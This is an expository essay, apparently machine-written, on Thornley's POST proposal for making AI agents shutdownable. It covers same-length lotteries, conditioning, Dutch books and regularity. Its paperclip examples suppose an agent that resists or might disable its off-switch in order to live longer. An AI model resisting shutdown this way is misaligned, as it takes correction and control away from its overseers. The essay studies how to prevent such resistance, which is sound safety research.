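# Must Competent Agents Always Choose Between Same-Length Lotteries? The Arguments from Conditioning and Dutch Books

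## Lotteries over lifespans, probabilities and bets

The shutdown problem is the problem of designing artificial agents that pursue goals competently and still let people switch them off. An agent can usually get more done while it is running, so a capable agent might come to treat its off-switch as an obstacle. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to care about what happens during their lives but have no preference between a shorter life and a longer one. This condition is called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST.

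As part of the case for POST, Thornley claims that if a competent agent gives a lifespan, such as shutdown after exactly ten timesteps, some probability under one available action, it gives that lifespan some probability under every available action. Thornley's reason is that an agent that assigned zero probability under one of those actions could never revise it and would take ruinous bets.

This claim concerns an agent's probabilities, while POST concerns its preferences. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent can satisfy the claim and still violate POST. For example, an agent that would do almost anything to stay running may still think that every lifespan is possible, whatever it does.

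### Lives and their lengths

A trajectory is a possible life of an agent, represented formally as a sequence of alternating states and actions that ends in shutdown. Each state-action pair is one timestep, and the trajectory-length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Thornley often uses the example of an agent that makes paperclips. If it makes 5 at timestep 1 and 4 at timestep 2, and humans shut it down at timestep 3, Thornley writes its trajectory as ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩. The length is 2 because the shutdown step does not count.

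In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents in small simulated worlds. In one, an agent moves around a grid and collects coins. Shutdown comes after 2 timesteps by default, but one cell holds a button that delays it by 1 timestep, so the agent can choose a trajectory-length of 2 or 3. The best it can do is collect a coin worth 2 on the shorter trajectory or a coin worth 4 on the longer one. No outcome depends on chance, and the agent determines its trajectory-length by pressing the button or leaving it alone.

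Few actions outside a grid come with that kind of guarantee. An action normally offers a lottery, which in this literature means a probability distribution over trajectories. The probabilities are the agent's own. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes this explicit in describing an earlier version of Thornley's framework, where the relevant uncertainty comes from the agent's beliefs about what its actions might cause. So an agent can face a lottery even when the facts are already settled, such as whether a button works. Suppose the grid agent assigns probability 0.1 to its button being broken. For the agent, pressing it is a lottery with probability 0.1 on a life of length 2 and 0.9 on a life of length 3.

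In an earlier post, *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley treats each trajectory as the lottery that yields it with probability 1, so a claim about lotteries also applies to single trajectories.

### Same-length, part-shared-length and different-length

Thornley sorts pairs of lotteries by asking which trajectory-lengths each of them gives positive probability. A little notation helps. Write 0.6|1| + 0.4|2| for a lottery that gives probability 0.6 to trajectories of length 1 and 0.4 to trajectories of length 2. Thornley's examples are these:

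- A = 0.6|1| + 0.4|2|
- B = 0.9|1| + 0.1|2|
- C = 1|1|
- D = 0.3|1| + 0.7|3|
- E = 0.2|3| + 0.8|4|

Two lotteries are same-length if and only if they assign positive probability to exactly the same lengths. They are part-shared-length if they share only some of these lengths, and different-length if they share none.

| Pair | Lengths with positive probability | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 and 2; 1 and 2 | same-length |
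| A and C | 1 and 2; only 1 | part-shared-length |
| A and D | 1 and 2; 1 and 3 | part-shared-length |
| A and E | 1 and 2; 3 and 4 | different-length |

The notation leaves out what happens during the lives because the classification doesn't depend on it. A and B would still be same-length if A yielded a thousand paperclips and B none.

The sizes of the probabilities make no difference either. Thornley gives a case in which an agent can resist shutdown or allow it. If it resists, shutdown comes at timestep 1 with probability 0.01 and at timestep 2 with probability 0.99. If it allows shutdown, these probabilities are swapped. The two actions still give same-length lotteries, because each gives both lifespans some chance. The term can mislead, since in ordinary speech nobody would say that these actions lead to lives of the same length.

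Changing a lifespan's probability from 0.01 to 0.99 doesn't affect whether two lotteries are same-length, but reducing it to zero can. For example, 0.999999|1| + 0.000001|2| is still same-length with A. Removing the last one-in-a-million chance of |2| gives C, which is only part-shared-length with A.

Two lotteries can be same-length even if they give some lengths zero probability, provided that those lengths are the same for both. A and B, for example, both give length 3 zero probability. Lotteries are not same-length when one gives zero probability to a length that the other gives positive probability, as happens to the grid agent with the doubtful button. Pressing gives 0.1|2| + 0.9|3|. If the agent is certain that shutdown comes on time when it doesn't press, then not pressing gives 1|2|, and the two lotteries are part-shared-length. They would be same-length only if the agent had some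 credence, however slight, that the delay might happen anyway, perhaps because of a fault in the timer.

This matters quite a lot for Thornley because Neutrality, the condition meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown, applies in its precise form only to same-length lotteries. Roughly, Neutrality requires that the agent never give anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths.

### Credences and how they change

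The probabilities in these lotteries are credences. A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy independently proposed this interpretation of probability in the 1920s, according to Understanding Uncertainty's *Subjective degree of belief*. Probabilities can also be interpreted as physical. To take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002), a radium atom has some physical probability of decaying within ten thousand years, which doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Two agents can, however, have different credences in the same proposition.

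Most of the theory assumes that credences obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no credence is negative, and a logical truth gets credence 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of the credences in each. So the credences in rain and in no rain must add up to 1.

Conditional probability is the probability of one thing given another. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, the usual definition is a ratio:

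P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E), provided that P(E) is above 0.

A fair die has a 1/6 probability of landing 1 and a 1/2 probability of landing odd. Landing 1 is one way of landing odd, so the probability that the die lands 1 given that it lands odd is 1/6 divided by 1/2, or 1/3. Thornley's claim about lifespans also uses conditional probabilities, but with an action in place of the evidence. It concerns the probability of a given trajectory-length, given that the agent takes a particular action.

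P(H|E) describes an agent's credences before it learns whether E is true. Conditioning, also known as conditionalization, is the rule that on learning E, the agent replaces its credence in H with its old credence in H given E. By this rule, an agent that learns that the die landed odd should raise its credence in 1 from 1/6 to 1/3.

The same rule applies to lifespans. Suppose an agent has the credences in lottery A, 0.6 for length 1 and 0.4 for length 2. It also thinks that if its operators plan to stop it after one timestep, there is a 0.1 probability that they will send a message telling it to start a long task. If they plan to stop it after two, the probability is 0.6. The joint probability of the message and length 1 is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and that of the message and length 2 is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the total probability of the message is 0.30. When the agent receives the message and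 conditions on it, its credence in length 1 falls to 0.06/0.30 = 0.2 and its credence in length 2 rises to 0.8.

The axioms do not entail this rule. Suppose an agent learns that the die landed odd and moves to credence 1/2 in 1, with 1/4 each for 3 and 5. Its credences obey the axioms both before and after the news, so any fault lies in the change from one set of credences to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* lists the laws of probability and the rule of conditionalization as separate elements of the Bayesian apparatus. Anyone who expects competent agents to condition therefore needs an argument beyond the argument for the axioms.

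### Credence as a price

Philosophers have long used bets to connect credences with conduct. Rabinowicz and Eriksson describe the traditional view. The buyer of a bet on a proposition pays a price and collects a stake if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for an agent that would be willing either to buy or to sell it. The agent's betting rate is the price of a fair bet divided by its stake, and on the traditional view this rate is the agent's credence in the proposition.

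Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. For an agent with credence 0.6 in rain, the ticket's fair price is 60 cents. If the agent buys at that price, it gains 40 cents if it rains and loses 60 cents if it doesn't, so its expected gain by its own credences is 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. It should be glad to buy the ticket for less than 60 cents or sell it for more.

Real agents do not always bet like this. They may refuse to gamble, or accept odds that do not match their credences for reasons unrelated to the weather. Some philosophers therefore treat credence as a basic notion instead of defining it by betting. But arguments that use bets need only a weaker connection between credence and betting. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out in detail, the premise is that a credence of 0.6 makes it acceptable to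 buy or sell the ticket for 60 cents, whether or not the agent ever gets the chance.

### A Dutch book on the weather

A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each acceptable by the agent's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.5 that it will not. These add up to 1.1, which violates the probability axioms. A bookmaker offers the agent a $1 ticket on rain for 60 cents and a $1 ticket on no rain for 50 cents. The agent finds both tickets acceptable because their prices match its credences. Together they cost $1.10, but exactly one will pay $1, so the agent loses 10 cents whether or not it rains.

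| Tomorrow | Rain ticket pays | No-rain ticket pays | Cost of both | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | $1 | $0 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |
| No rain | $0 | $1 | $1.10 | −$0.10 |

Exactly one ticket pays out, so the agent gets $1 back for its $1.10 and loses 10 cents whatever the weather. With stakes of $1,000, it would lose $100. If the credences had been 0.5 and 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the agent instead, and the agent would have collected 90 cents and paid out $1.

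The Dutch book theorem generalises the trick. If betting rates break the axioms, some set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955: if the rates obey the axioms, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. The converse matters just as much, because there would be little point in obeying the axioms if doing so didn't protect against a guaranteed loss.

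It is less clear why being open to a Dutch book is so bad. The agent with credences of 0.6 and 0.5 could decline to bet and lose nothing. A confused bookmaker might even buy both tickets from the agent at its own prices, giving it a certain 10 cents. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Ramsey and de Finetti both thought the fault was a kind of inconsistency, and that seems to be a better explanation of the weather case. The agent prices the pair of tickets at $1.10, but the pair is worth $1 because exactly one ticket must pay $1.

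### Zero, and Cromwell's rule

None of this rules out a credence of zero. An agent with the credences in lottery C gives length 1 a credence of 1 and length 2 a credence of 0. These credences satisfy the axioms, since neither is negative and they add up to 1. By the converse theorem, no finite set of bets at those rates guarantees a loss. The agent is open only to a weak Dutch book, a set of acceptable bets that may lose money and cannot gain any.

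Ruling out zero probabilities therefore requires a further principle, regularity, which says that every possible proposition must get a credence above zero. Regularity is much more controversial than the axioms. Cromwell's rule is the closely related advice to reserve probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic can show to be false or true.

The name comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who took it from a letter that Oliver Cromwell wrote to the Church of Scotland in 1650. According to Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, Cromwell was camped outside Edinburgh and wanted the Church to withdraw its support for the return of Charles II. He asked its members to "think it possible you may be mistaken". In a more technical work, *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley called zero probabilities "in a sense, unreasonable".

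The rule leaves open how small a positive probability may be. Lindley's example was the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, for which he thought a probability of one in a million was enough. If only a zero probability keeps two lotteries from being same-length, replacing it with one in a million would make them same-length.

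## The argument that competence requires same-length lotteries

The claim about zero probabilities answers an objection to POST. Thornley uses "preference" in a behavioural sense. An agent that prefers X to Y always chooses X, while an agent that lacks a preference chooses stochastically between them. A POST-agent has no preference between lives of different lengths, so it chooses stochastically between them. Thorstad notes that in a grid with a delay button, an agent trained towards POST randomises between the shorter and longer lives.

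Randomising between lives of different lengths does no harm in a grid. But a deployed agent could also get a longer life by resisting shutdown. If it saw resisting and allowing shutdown as two lives of different lengths, it would randomise there too, and sometimes it would resist. Thornley replies that agents capable enough to deploy will never face the choice in that form, because they will always choose between same-length lotteries.

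### The argument in steps

Thornley's version of January 2026 gives the argument in a single paragraph. The abstract of the July 2026 revision presents the same proposal and the same main result. Take an agent with two available actions, a and b, whose lotteries are not same-length. The argument then goes like this:

1. Some trajectory-length l has positive probability given one action, say a, and zero probability given the other, b.
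2. If the agent performs b, its credence in l becomes zero.
3. A competent agent updates its credences by conditioning on its evidence.
4. Conditioning never raises a credence of zero, so the agent will give l no credence whatever it observes later.
5. An agent with zero credence in l will bet against l on any terms, however bad.
6. An agent like that is not competent.
7. So competent agents always choose between same-length lotteries.

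To show how bad this would be, Thornley imagines God telling the agent that its trajectory-length will be l. The agent still gives l zero credence. God then offers a bet that loses the agent everything if its trajectory-length is l and gains it nothing otherwise, and the agent "might accept". "Might" is the right word, because the bet has zero expected value by the agent's credences, so the agent has no reason to accept or refuse.

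The steps are claims of quite different kinds.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Length l has positive probability given a and zero given b | Follows from the definition of same-length lotteries |
| After b, the agent's credence in l is zero | Assumption about how the agent updates on its own action |
| Competent agents condition | Norm of rationality, used as a prediction |
| Conditioning never raises a zero | Mathematics |
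| A zero credence leads to ruinous bets | Norm linking credence to betting, used as a prediction |
| An agent that does this is not competent | Judgement about what competence is |

The argument assumes that the agent is certain of its own action. Before acting, the agent assigns l a probability of zero given b. To reach an unconditional credence of zero in l, it has to become certain that it did b and condition on that. Suppose instead that it thinks there is a 1% chance that its command misfired and it did a. If l has probability 0.5 given a, the agent still has a credence of 0.005 in l. This isn't a serious gap, since an agent can usually tell what it has done, but the argument does rely on conditioning before any outside evidence comes in.

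The two norms matter more. Thornley writes that there are many reasons to expect competent artificial agents to condition, and cites two. One is the Dutch-book argument that an agent with any other updating rule will accept packages of bets that guarantee a loss. The other is a family of arguments that conditioning is, in various senses, uniquely best for accuracy. Both are about how an agent ought to update, so they support a prediction about trained agents only if something, such as training or competition, pushes those agents to update that way. The same goes for the betting norm, since real agents may turn down bets that their credences make acceptable.

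Even if competence rules out these zeros, applying the conclusion to real systems requires a prediction outside the numbered steps, that the systems people deploy will be competent in this sense. Thornley expects them to be by the time they are capable enough to operate in the wider world.

The argument also seems to prove more than its conclusion. Once the agent has done b, the probability of l given a no longer matters. An agent that gave length 10 zero probability under every action would be just as unable to learn from evidence about length 10 and just as willing to bet against it, yet its lotteries would be same-length as far as length 10 is concerned. The comparison with a only guarantees that the agent regards l as a live possibility. So if the argument works, it supports something close to regularity for lifespans, on which a competent agent gives every possible lifespan some credence,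 whatever it does. Objections to regularity could therefore apply to the argument too.

### From trajectories to lotteries

To see why Thornley needs the claim, it helps to follow the route from POST to an agent that allows shutdown.

Under POST, an agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories, but no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths. A POST-agent that cares about paperclips may prefer ⟨5, 4, shutdown⟩ to ⟨5, 3, shutdown⟩, since both lives have length 2. But it has no preference between either of these and ⟨1, shutdown⟩, and adding a million paperclips to the longer life wouldn't change that.

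POST is a condition on preferences between trajectories, but deployed agents face lotteries. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024), Thornley, Roman and colleagues say they train for POST because, along with other conditions that advanced agents will probably satisfy, it leads to a desirable pattern of preferences over "true lotteries". The first step toward this pattern is Preferences Only Between Same-Length Lotteries (POSL). Thornley thinks developers could train agents to satisfy POSL directly, but also derives it from POST and three conditions on competent agents.

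Under a condition called Negative Dominance, an agent that prefers lottery X to lottery Y must prefer some possible trajectory of X to some possible trajectory of Y. If X and Y are different-length lotteries, they have no trajectory lengths in common, so by POST the agent has no preference between any trajectory of X and any trajectory of Y. It therefore has no preference between X and Y.

Part-shared-length lotteries are harder. Suppose an agent wants money in its user's bank account. Option P gives $3 in a life of length 1 for certain. Option Q gives a 2/3 chance of $2 in a life of length 1 and a 1/3 chance of $5 in a life of length 2. It seems that a POST-agent should prefer P, because two times out of three P gives more money in a life of the same length, and otherwise the agent has no preference between the two outcomes.

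Thornley shows that preferences like this go round in a circle. Let there be three equally likely states of the world, and add four more options:

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 | $3, length 1 |
| Q | $2, length 1 | $2, length 1 | $5, length 2 |
| R | $1, length 1 | $4, length 2 | $4, length 2 |
| S | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 | $3, length 2 |
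| T | $5, length 1 | $2, length 2 | $2, length 2 |
| U | $4, length 1 | $4, length 1 | $1, length 2 |

Each option is better than the one below it in two states, and in the other state the lives differ in length. U is better than P in the same way. So an agent that prefers P to Q for this reason should also prefer Q to R, R to S, S to T, T to U and U to P. These preferences violate Acyclicity, the condition that preferences never form a cycle.

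The remaining condition, Non-Arbitrariness, extends the preference from one pair to all of them. It requires that an agent that prefers one part-shared-length lottery to another also has a preference whenever an option gives a preferred trajectory with high enough probability and never a dispreferred one. If two states out of three don't make the probability high enough, a table with more states produces the same cycle. Non-Arbitrariness is probably the most questionable of the three conditions. An agent could avoid the cycle by having preferences in some of these clear cases and not in others, and it isn't obvious that training would remove every such irregularity.

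### Paying to shift the odds

The next condition is If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts (ILPACS). Roughly, an agent that lacks a preference between some lotteries disprefers costly shifts of probability between them.

Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that gives away a free ice cream, with a wheel to decide the flavour. The customer has no preference between the five flavours on the wheel. For a dollar, the vendor offers to bias the wheel towards any one of them, though he can't reduce any flavour's probability to zero. The customer should keep the dollar. If some flavour were worth paying for, it would be strange for the customer to spin the wheel happily on days when they could pick a flavour.

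For ILPACS, Thornley also explains how training could produce the behaviour. The user of a coffee-fetching agent won't mind if it chooses at random between two identical cups. But if the agent bribes the barista to make the right-hand cup more likely, it wastes the user's money, so training will discourage the bribes. The argument against zero probabilities relies on what competence requires and includes no account of how training would remove the zeros.

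In its precise form, ILPACS compares two lotteries that break into the same number of parts:

X = p₁X₁ + p₂X₂ + … + pₙXₙ

Y = q₁Y₁ + q₂Y₂ + … + qₙYₙ

Suppose the agent has no preference between any of the X parts. Suppose also that it weakly prefers each X part to the matching Y part (it prefers the X part or is indifferent), and that it strictly prefers at least one X part to its match. If every p and every q lies strictly between 0 and 1, then the agent prefers X to Y. Moving from X to Y shifts the probabilities from the p's to the q's and replaces at least one part with a part the agent likes less.

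POSL and ILPACS together imply Neutrality, which the earlier section described as never giving anything up to shift probability between trajectory-lengths. Precisely, an agent satisfies Neutrality if it always chooses X over Y whenever three things are true:

- X and Y are same-length lotteries.
- For some length with positive probability, the agent prefers X to Y conditional on that length.
- For every length with positive probability, the agent weakly prefers X to Y conditional on that length.

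Thornley notes that *The Shutdown Problem* used a similar condition called Timestep Dominance. In the grid experiments, Cullen and colleagues use "Neutrality" differently, for a score of how evenly an agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. An agent choosing between two lengths scores 1 if it takes each half the time and 0 if it always takes the same one. An agent can satisfy the Neutrality condition without scoring well, because the condition concerns what the agent will give up, while the score concerns which lengths it ends up with.

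The proof of Neutrality divides lotteries X and Y by length. X₁ is what X gives if the agent's life has the shortest possible length, X₂ is what X gives at the next shortest, and so on. Any two of these parts are different-length lotteries, so by POSL the agent has no preference between them. The second and third conditions of Neutrality make choosing Y over X costly. ILPACS then implies that the agent prefers X, so it always chooses X.

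The proof needs the lotteries to be same-length when it divides them into parts. X and Y must have parts for exactly the same lengths, and each part must have a positive probability. If Y gave length 2 zero probability, "Y conditional on length 2" would be undefined, because the ratio that defines conditional probability would have a denominator of zero, so there would be nothing to compare with X₂. The informal example meets the same requirement because the ice cream vendor can't bring any flavour down to zero.

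### Allowing shutdown when shutdown is certain

Suppose a POST-agent cares only about paperclips and knows that humans want to shut it down. If it allows shutdown, it makes 1 paperclip at timestep 1 and 2 more at timestep 2 if it is still running. If it resists, the effort keeps it from making the first paperclip, but it still makes 2 at timestep 2 if it is still running. A life of length 1 therefore yields 1 paperclip under Allow and 0 under Resist, and a life of length 2 yields 3 under Allow and 2 under Resist.

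Thornley works through this case with a 0.1 chance of reaching length 2 under Allow and a 0.9 chance under Resist. The agent would expect to make 1.8 paperclips by resisting and only 1.2 by allowing shutdown, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. But Allow is better at each length and the lotteries are same-length, so Neutrality implies that the POST-agent always chooses Allow.

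In another version of the case, only the probabilities change. Resist gives length 1 with probability 0.01 and length 2 with probability 0.99, and the agent is certain that its life will have length 1 if it allows shutdown. Allow is 1|1|, and Resist is 0.01|1| + 0.99|2|. These lotteries are part-shared-length, so POSL applies rather than Neutrality, and it leaves the agent with no preference between them. Without a preference, the agent chooses stochastically, so it sometimes resists shutdown.

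Making the agent lose more by resisting doesn't help here. Even if it would lose a thousand paperclips at timestep 1, POSL would still leave it without a preference.

Now suppose that one chance in a million under Allow moves from length 1 to length 2, perhaps because the agent thinks the off-switch could fail. Allow becomes 0.999999|1| + 0.000001|2|, so the two lotteries are same-length. The agent prefers 1 paperclip to 0 at length 1, and 3 to 2 at length 2. All the conditions of Neutrality hold, so the agent always allows shutdown.

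| Allow | Resist | Relation | Expected paperclips: Allow, Resist | What the POST-agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9\|1\| + 0.1\|2\| | 0.1\|1\| + 0.9\|2\| | same-length | 1.2, 1.8 | always allows |
| 1\|1\| | 0.01\|1\| + 0.99\|2\| | part-shared-length | 1, 1.98 | sometimes resists |
| 0.999999\|1\| + 0.000001\|2\| | 0.01\|1\| + 0.99\|2\| | same-length | 1.000002, 1.98 | always allows |

The agent's expectations in the last two rows are almost identical, and an expected-paperclip maximiser would treat the two cases alike. The POST-agent sometimes resists in one case and never resists in the other, because of a one-in-a-million difference in credence. The direction of this change is also unwelcome, since the agent with complete confidence in its off-switch is the one that might try to disable it.

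The same problem arises if the agent is certain that resisting would get it a second timestep. Resist would then be 1|2|, so even if the agent had some doubt that the off-switch would work, Allow and Resist would share only length 2, and the agent would again choose stochastically. So the agent needs some credence that allowing shutdown will fail to stop it on time and some credence that resisting will fail to prevent shutdown.

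The general result needs two more conditions. The first is Maximality, which covers choices with more than two options. Under Maximality, the agent never chooses an option that it disprefers to another available one, and it chooses stochastically among the rest. The second, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), holds in a situation if, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that is same-length with it, better at some length and at least as good at every length. Given Neutrality and Maximality, the agent never resists where ReSIC holds.

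Thornley thinks that ReSIC is almost always true, because resisting takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its goals. But this reason only supports ReSIC's requirements about what is better at each length. ReSIC also requires the options to be same-length. That doesn't follow from resisting using up resources, however many it uses, so the support for this requirement has to come from the argument about competence.

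Someone might object to choosing length by length at all. Thorstad compares an agent trained to choose this way to a tax-dodger who reasons that, jailed or not, he will be better off if he doesn't pay. The reasoning fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Thornley considers a similar case from the philosopher James Joyce, in which a shady character asks for $10 to protect a parked car. Whether or not the windshield is smashed, the owner would prefer to have kept the $10, but paying makes a smashed windshield much less likely.

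Thornley answers that the owner should pay because they prefer paying and having an intact windshield to not paying and having a smashed one. A POST-agent has no matching preference for a longer life in which it gives something up over a shorter life in which it doesn't. This seems right as a defence of the agent's consistency, but Thorstad's complaint is mainly about usefulness, and a consistent agent can still give up work that its users wanted.

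### Whether the claim makes POST trivial

In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter asked whether the claim about competence makes POST trivial. The commenter suggested that if competent agents always choose between same-length lotteries, then it seems we can assume without loss of generality that every competent agent satisfies POST. This suggestion has some force, because on a behavioural account, an agent shows a preference between a short life and a long one by choosing between them. If competent agents never face that choice, it is hard to see how their behaviour could violate POST.

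The reply was "Not quite", because the claim is about credences rather than preferences. An agent can satisfy it and still violate POST by preferring some length-2 trajectory to some length-1 trajectory.

The last row of the paperclip table shows the practical difference. An agent with exactly those credences that maximises expected paperclips always resists shutdown, because 1.98 is more than 1.000002. An agent with the same credences that satisfies POSL and ILPACS always allows it. Both face only same-length lotteries, so the claim is true of both. But only the first will give up a paperclip for a better chance of a longer life, and that difference affects their choices between lotteries even if neither ever gets to choose between two fixed lifespans.

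Thornley accepts that the gaps in a POST-agent's preferences play only an indirect role after deployment. Under a strengthened form of Neutrality, the agent's preferences over same-length lotteries are complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two or is strictly indifferent between them. If deployed agents choose only between same-length lotteries, they never face a choice where their preferences have a gap. Developers instil the gaps during training by giving the agent choices between different-length lotteries, and the gaps later make it ignore the probabilities of different lifespans.

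The timing of training therefore matters. A simple agent in a grid without chance can be certain how long each path lasts, so its developers can offer it different-length options. If an agent were already competent when this training began, Thornley's own argument would apply during training too. The agent would give every lifespan some credence under every action, so its developers could offer it only choices that were nearly different-length.

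## Why conditioning never raises a probability of zero

The fourth step of Thornley's argument is that conditioning never raises a credence of zero. The proof is short. Let H be a hypothesis with P(H) = 0, and let E be a piece of evidence with P(E) above 0. Whenever H and E are both true, H is true, so P(H and E) can't be greater than P(H). Probabilities are never negative, so P(H and E) must also be 0. Therefore:

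P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0 / P(E) = 0

An agent that conditions on E keeps its credence of 0 in H. The same proof applies to every later piece of evidence, however strongly it supports H. Conditioning also never lowers a credence of 1, since a credence of 1 in H means a credence of 0 in its negation.

The agent still updates on the evidence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in length 1, 0.4 in length 2 and zero in length 3. It thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its operators will send a message saying that it will run for three timesteps. It is certain that it won't run for that long, so all of that probability belongs to cases where the message is false. So when the message arrives and the agent conditions on it, it becomes certain that its operators are mistaken or lying. Likewise, when God announces the lifespan of Thornley's agent, the agent can believe that it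 heard a voice, but it will be certain that what the voice said was false.

### Zero compared with one in a trillion

The proof also has a version in terms of odds. The odds on H are P(H) divided by P(not-H), and conditioning multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if H is false:

P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

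If P(H) is 0, the odds start at 0, and multiplying 0 by any finite number gives 0.

The usual definition of P(E|H) divides by P(H), so it leaves P(E|H) undefined when P(H) is 0. Unlike the first proof, the odds version therefore needs a hypothesis that itself determines how probable the evidence is. For example, "This coin has heads on both sides" makes heads certain on every toss, whatever anyone's credence in it.

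Odds make it easy to compare a credence of zero with a very small one. Suppose one agent gives H a credence of one in a trillion (10^-12) and another gives it 0. Both make a series of observations, each 1,000 times more likely if H is true than if it is false. The observations are independent given H and given not-H, so their likelihood ratios multiply.

| Observations so far | Odds on H, starting from 10^-12 | Credence in H | Credence in H, starting from 0 |
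|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 10^-12 | 10^-12 | 0 |
| 1 | about 10^-9 | about 10^-9 | 0 |
| 2 | about 10^-6 | about 10^-6 | 0 |
| 3 | about 0.001 | about 0.001 | 0 |
| 4 | about 1 | about 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | about 1,000 | about 0.999 | 0 |

Four observations multiply the odds by 1,000^4, or 10^12, which brings the first agent to even odds. The second agent's probability is still zero. For most of this time, their bets would be hard to tell apart. After three observations, the first agent would still pay only a tenth of a cent for a ticket worth $1 if H is true, but after the fourth it would pay 50 cents.

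Similarly, in Lindley's example, someone who gives the moon a one-in-a-million chance of being made of green cheese needs only two observations of this strength to reach even odds. Someone who starts at zero would stay at zero even if, as Lindley imagined, an army of astronauts came home with samples of the cheese.

For observations of this strength, an agent needs one more observation each time its prior is made 1,000 times smaller. A prior of 10^-30 needs ten. A prior of 10^-3,000,000 needs a million, which is more than an agent that runs for ten timesteps is likely to get. In practice, such an agent is about as unable to learn how long it will run as one that started at zero. So if competence requires being able to learn this, the agent's credence has to be large enough for the evidence it can expect, not just positive. Thornley concludes only that the credence is positive, which is all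 that the definition of same-length lotteries requires but less than a competent agent would want.

### The charge of stubbornness

In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), David Lewis argued for regularity on the grounds that conditioning never raises a probability of zero. He wrote that someone who violated regularity and learned by conditioning would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions", however strong the evidence for them. In the same year, Brian Skyrms asked how a proposition with a prior probability of zero could ever get a nonzero posterior probability.

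Lewis was writing about an initial credence function, meaning the credences of a reasonable agent before it has any evidence about the world, so he did not rule out credences of zero later on. Conditioning creates zeros, since an agent that becomes certain of E must give not-E a credence of 0. For example, an agent that has already run for three timesteps should give length 2 a credence of 0. But this kind of zero is the same under every action, so it doesn't stop the agent's lotteries from being same-length.

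Lewis took conditioning to be one reasonable way of learning from experience, and said he did not need the stronger claim that it is the only one. Thornley's argument, however, depends on something close to the stronger claim, because a competent agent that could update in some other way might be able to raise a probability of zero.

Thornley cites Lewis, Skyrms and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences* (2014) for the claim that the agent will never again give the lifespan a positive probability. Easwaran sets out the proof and agrees with the mathematics, but his aim is to reject the argument for regularity that Lewis and Skyrms built on it. He thinks the weak premise is the definition of conditional probability as a ratio, which limits the proof to evidence that had a positive probability.

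### Evidence that had probability zero

When a hypothesis H has probability zero, the agent's credence in it stays at zero after conditioning. A separate problem arises when the evidence E has probability zero. The ratio P(H and E) / P(E) then has no value, so the formula gives the agent no new credences. Lewis gave both problems as reasons for regularity.

The grid agent with the delay button could run into the second problem. Suppose the agent is certain that shutdown will come after timestep 2 if it leaves the button alone. It leaves the button alone, but the timer fails and the agent finds itself still running, which it had given a credence of zero. Conditioning on this event means dividing zero by zero, so the agent has no credence in any lifespan or in anything else, such as where the coins are.

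Giving zero credence to a length doesn't always lead to this. Suppose an agent gives positive credence to lengths 4 and 6 but none to length 5. Staying alive won't surprise it, since every timestep it reaches is compatible with a life of length 6. It will remain certain that shutdown won't come right after timestep 5, whatever its operators tell it. An agent can live longer than it thought possible only if it gives zero credence to every life beyond some length.

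So the persistence proof has a gap. Under the ratio definition, the agent still never again assigns the lifespan a positive probability, but after evidence with probability zero, this is true only because the agent has no probabilities to assign. A better definition of conditional probability could give the agent probabilities even after such evidence.

### Uncertain evidence

Ordinary conditioning makes the agent certain of its evidence. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought that this was unrealistic, because people rarely learn anything for certain. In the rule now known as Jeffrey conditioning, experience changes the agent's credence in E to some new value, which may be less than 1, and the agent adjusts its other credences to fit:

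P_new(H) = P_old(H|E) × P_new(E) + P_old(H|not-E) × P_new(not-E)

The two conditional credences stay as they were, a requirement known as rigidity. If P_new(E) is 1, the formula reduces to ordinary conditioning.

In the earlier example, an agent's operators might send a message telling it to start a long task. The agent's credence in length 1 was 0.6. This would fall to 0.2 if the message came, and rise to 0.54/0.70, or about 0.77, if it didn't. Suppose the agent instead receives a burst of static that leaves it 70% confident that the message was sent. By Jeffrey's rule, its credence in length 1 becomes 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.77 × 0.3, or about 0.37, and its credence in length 2 becomes about 0.63.

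The agent's credence in length 3 was zero and remains zero. When P_old(H) was 0 and both E and not-E had positive probability, both conditional credences are 0 by the persistence proof, so the new credence is 0 × P_new(E) + 0 × P_new(not-E) = 0. This holds for any number of possible pieces of evidence. Jeffrey conditioning doesn't help with the second problem either. As Easwaran points out, it uses the same conditional credences as the ordinary rule and is undefined wherever they are.

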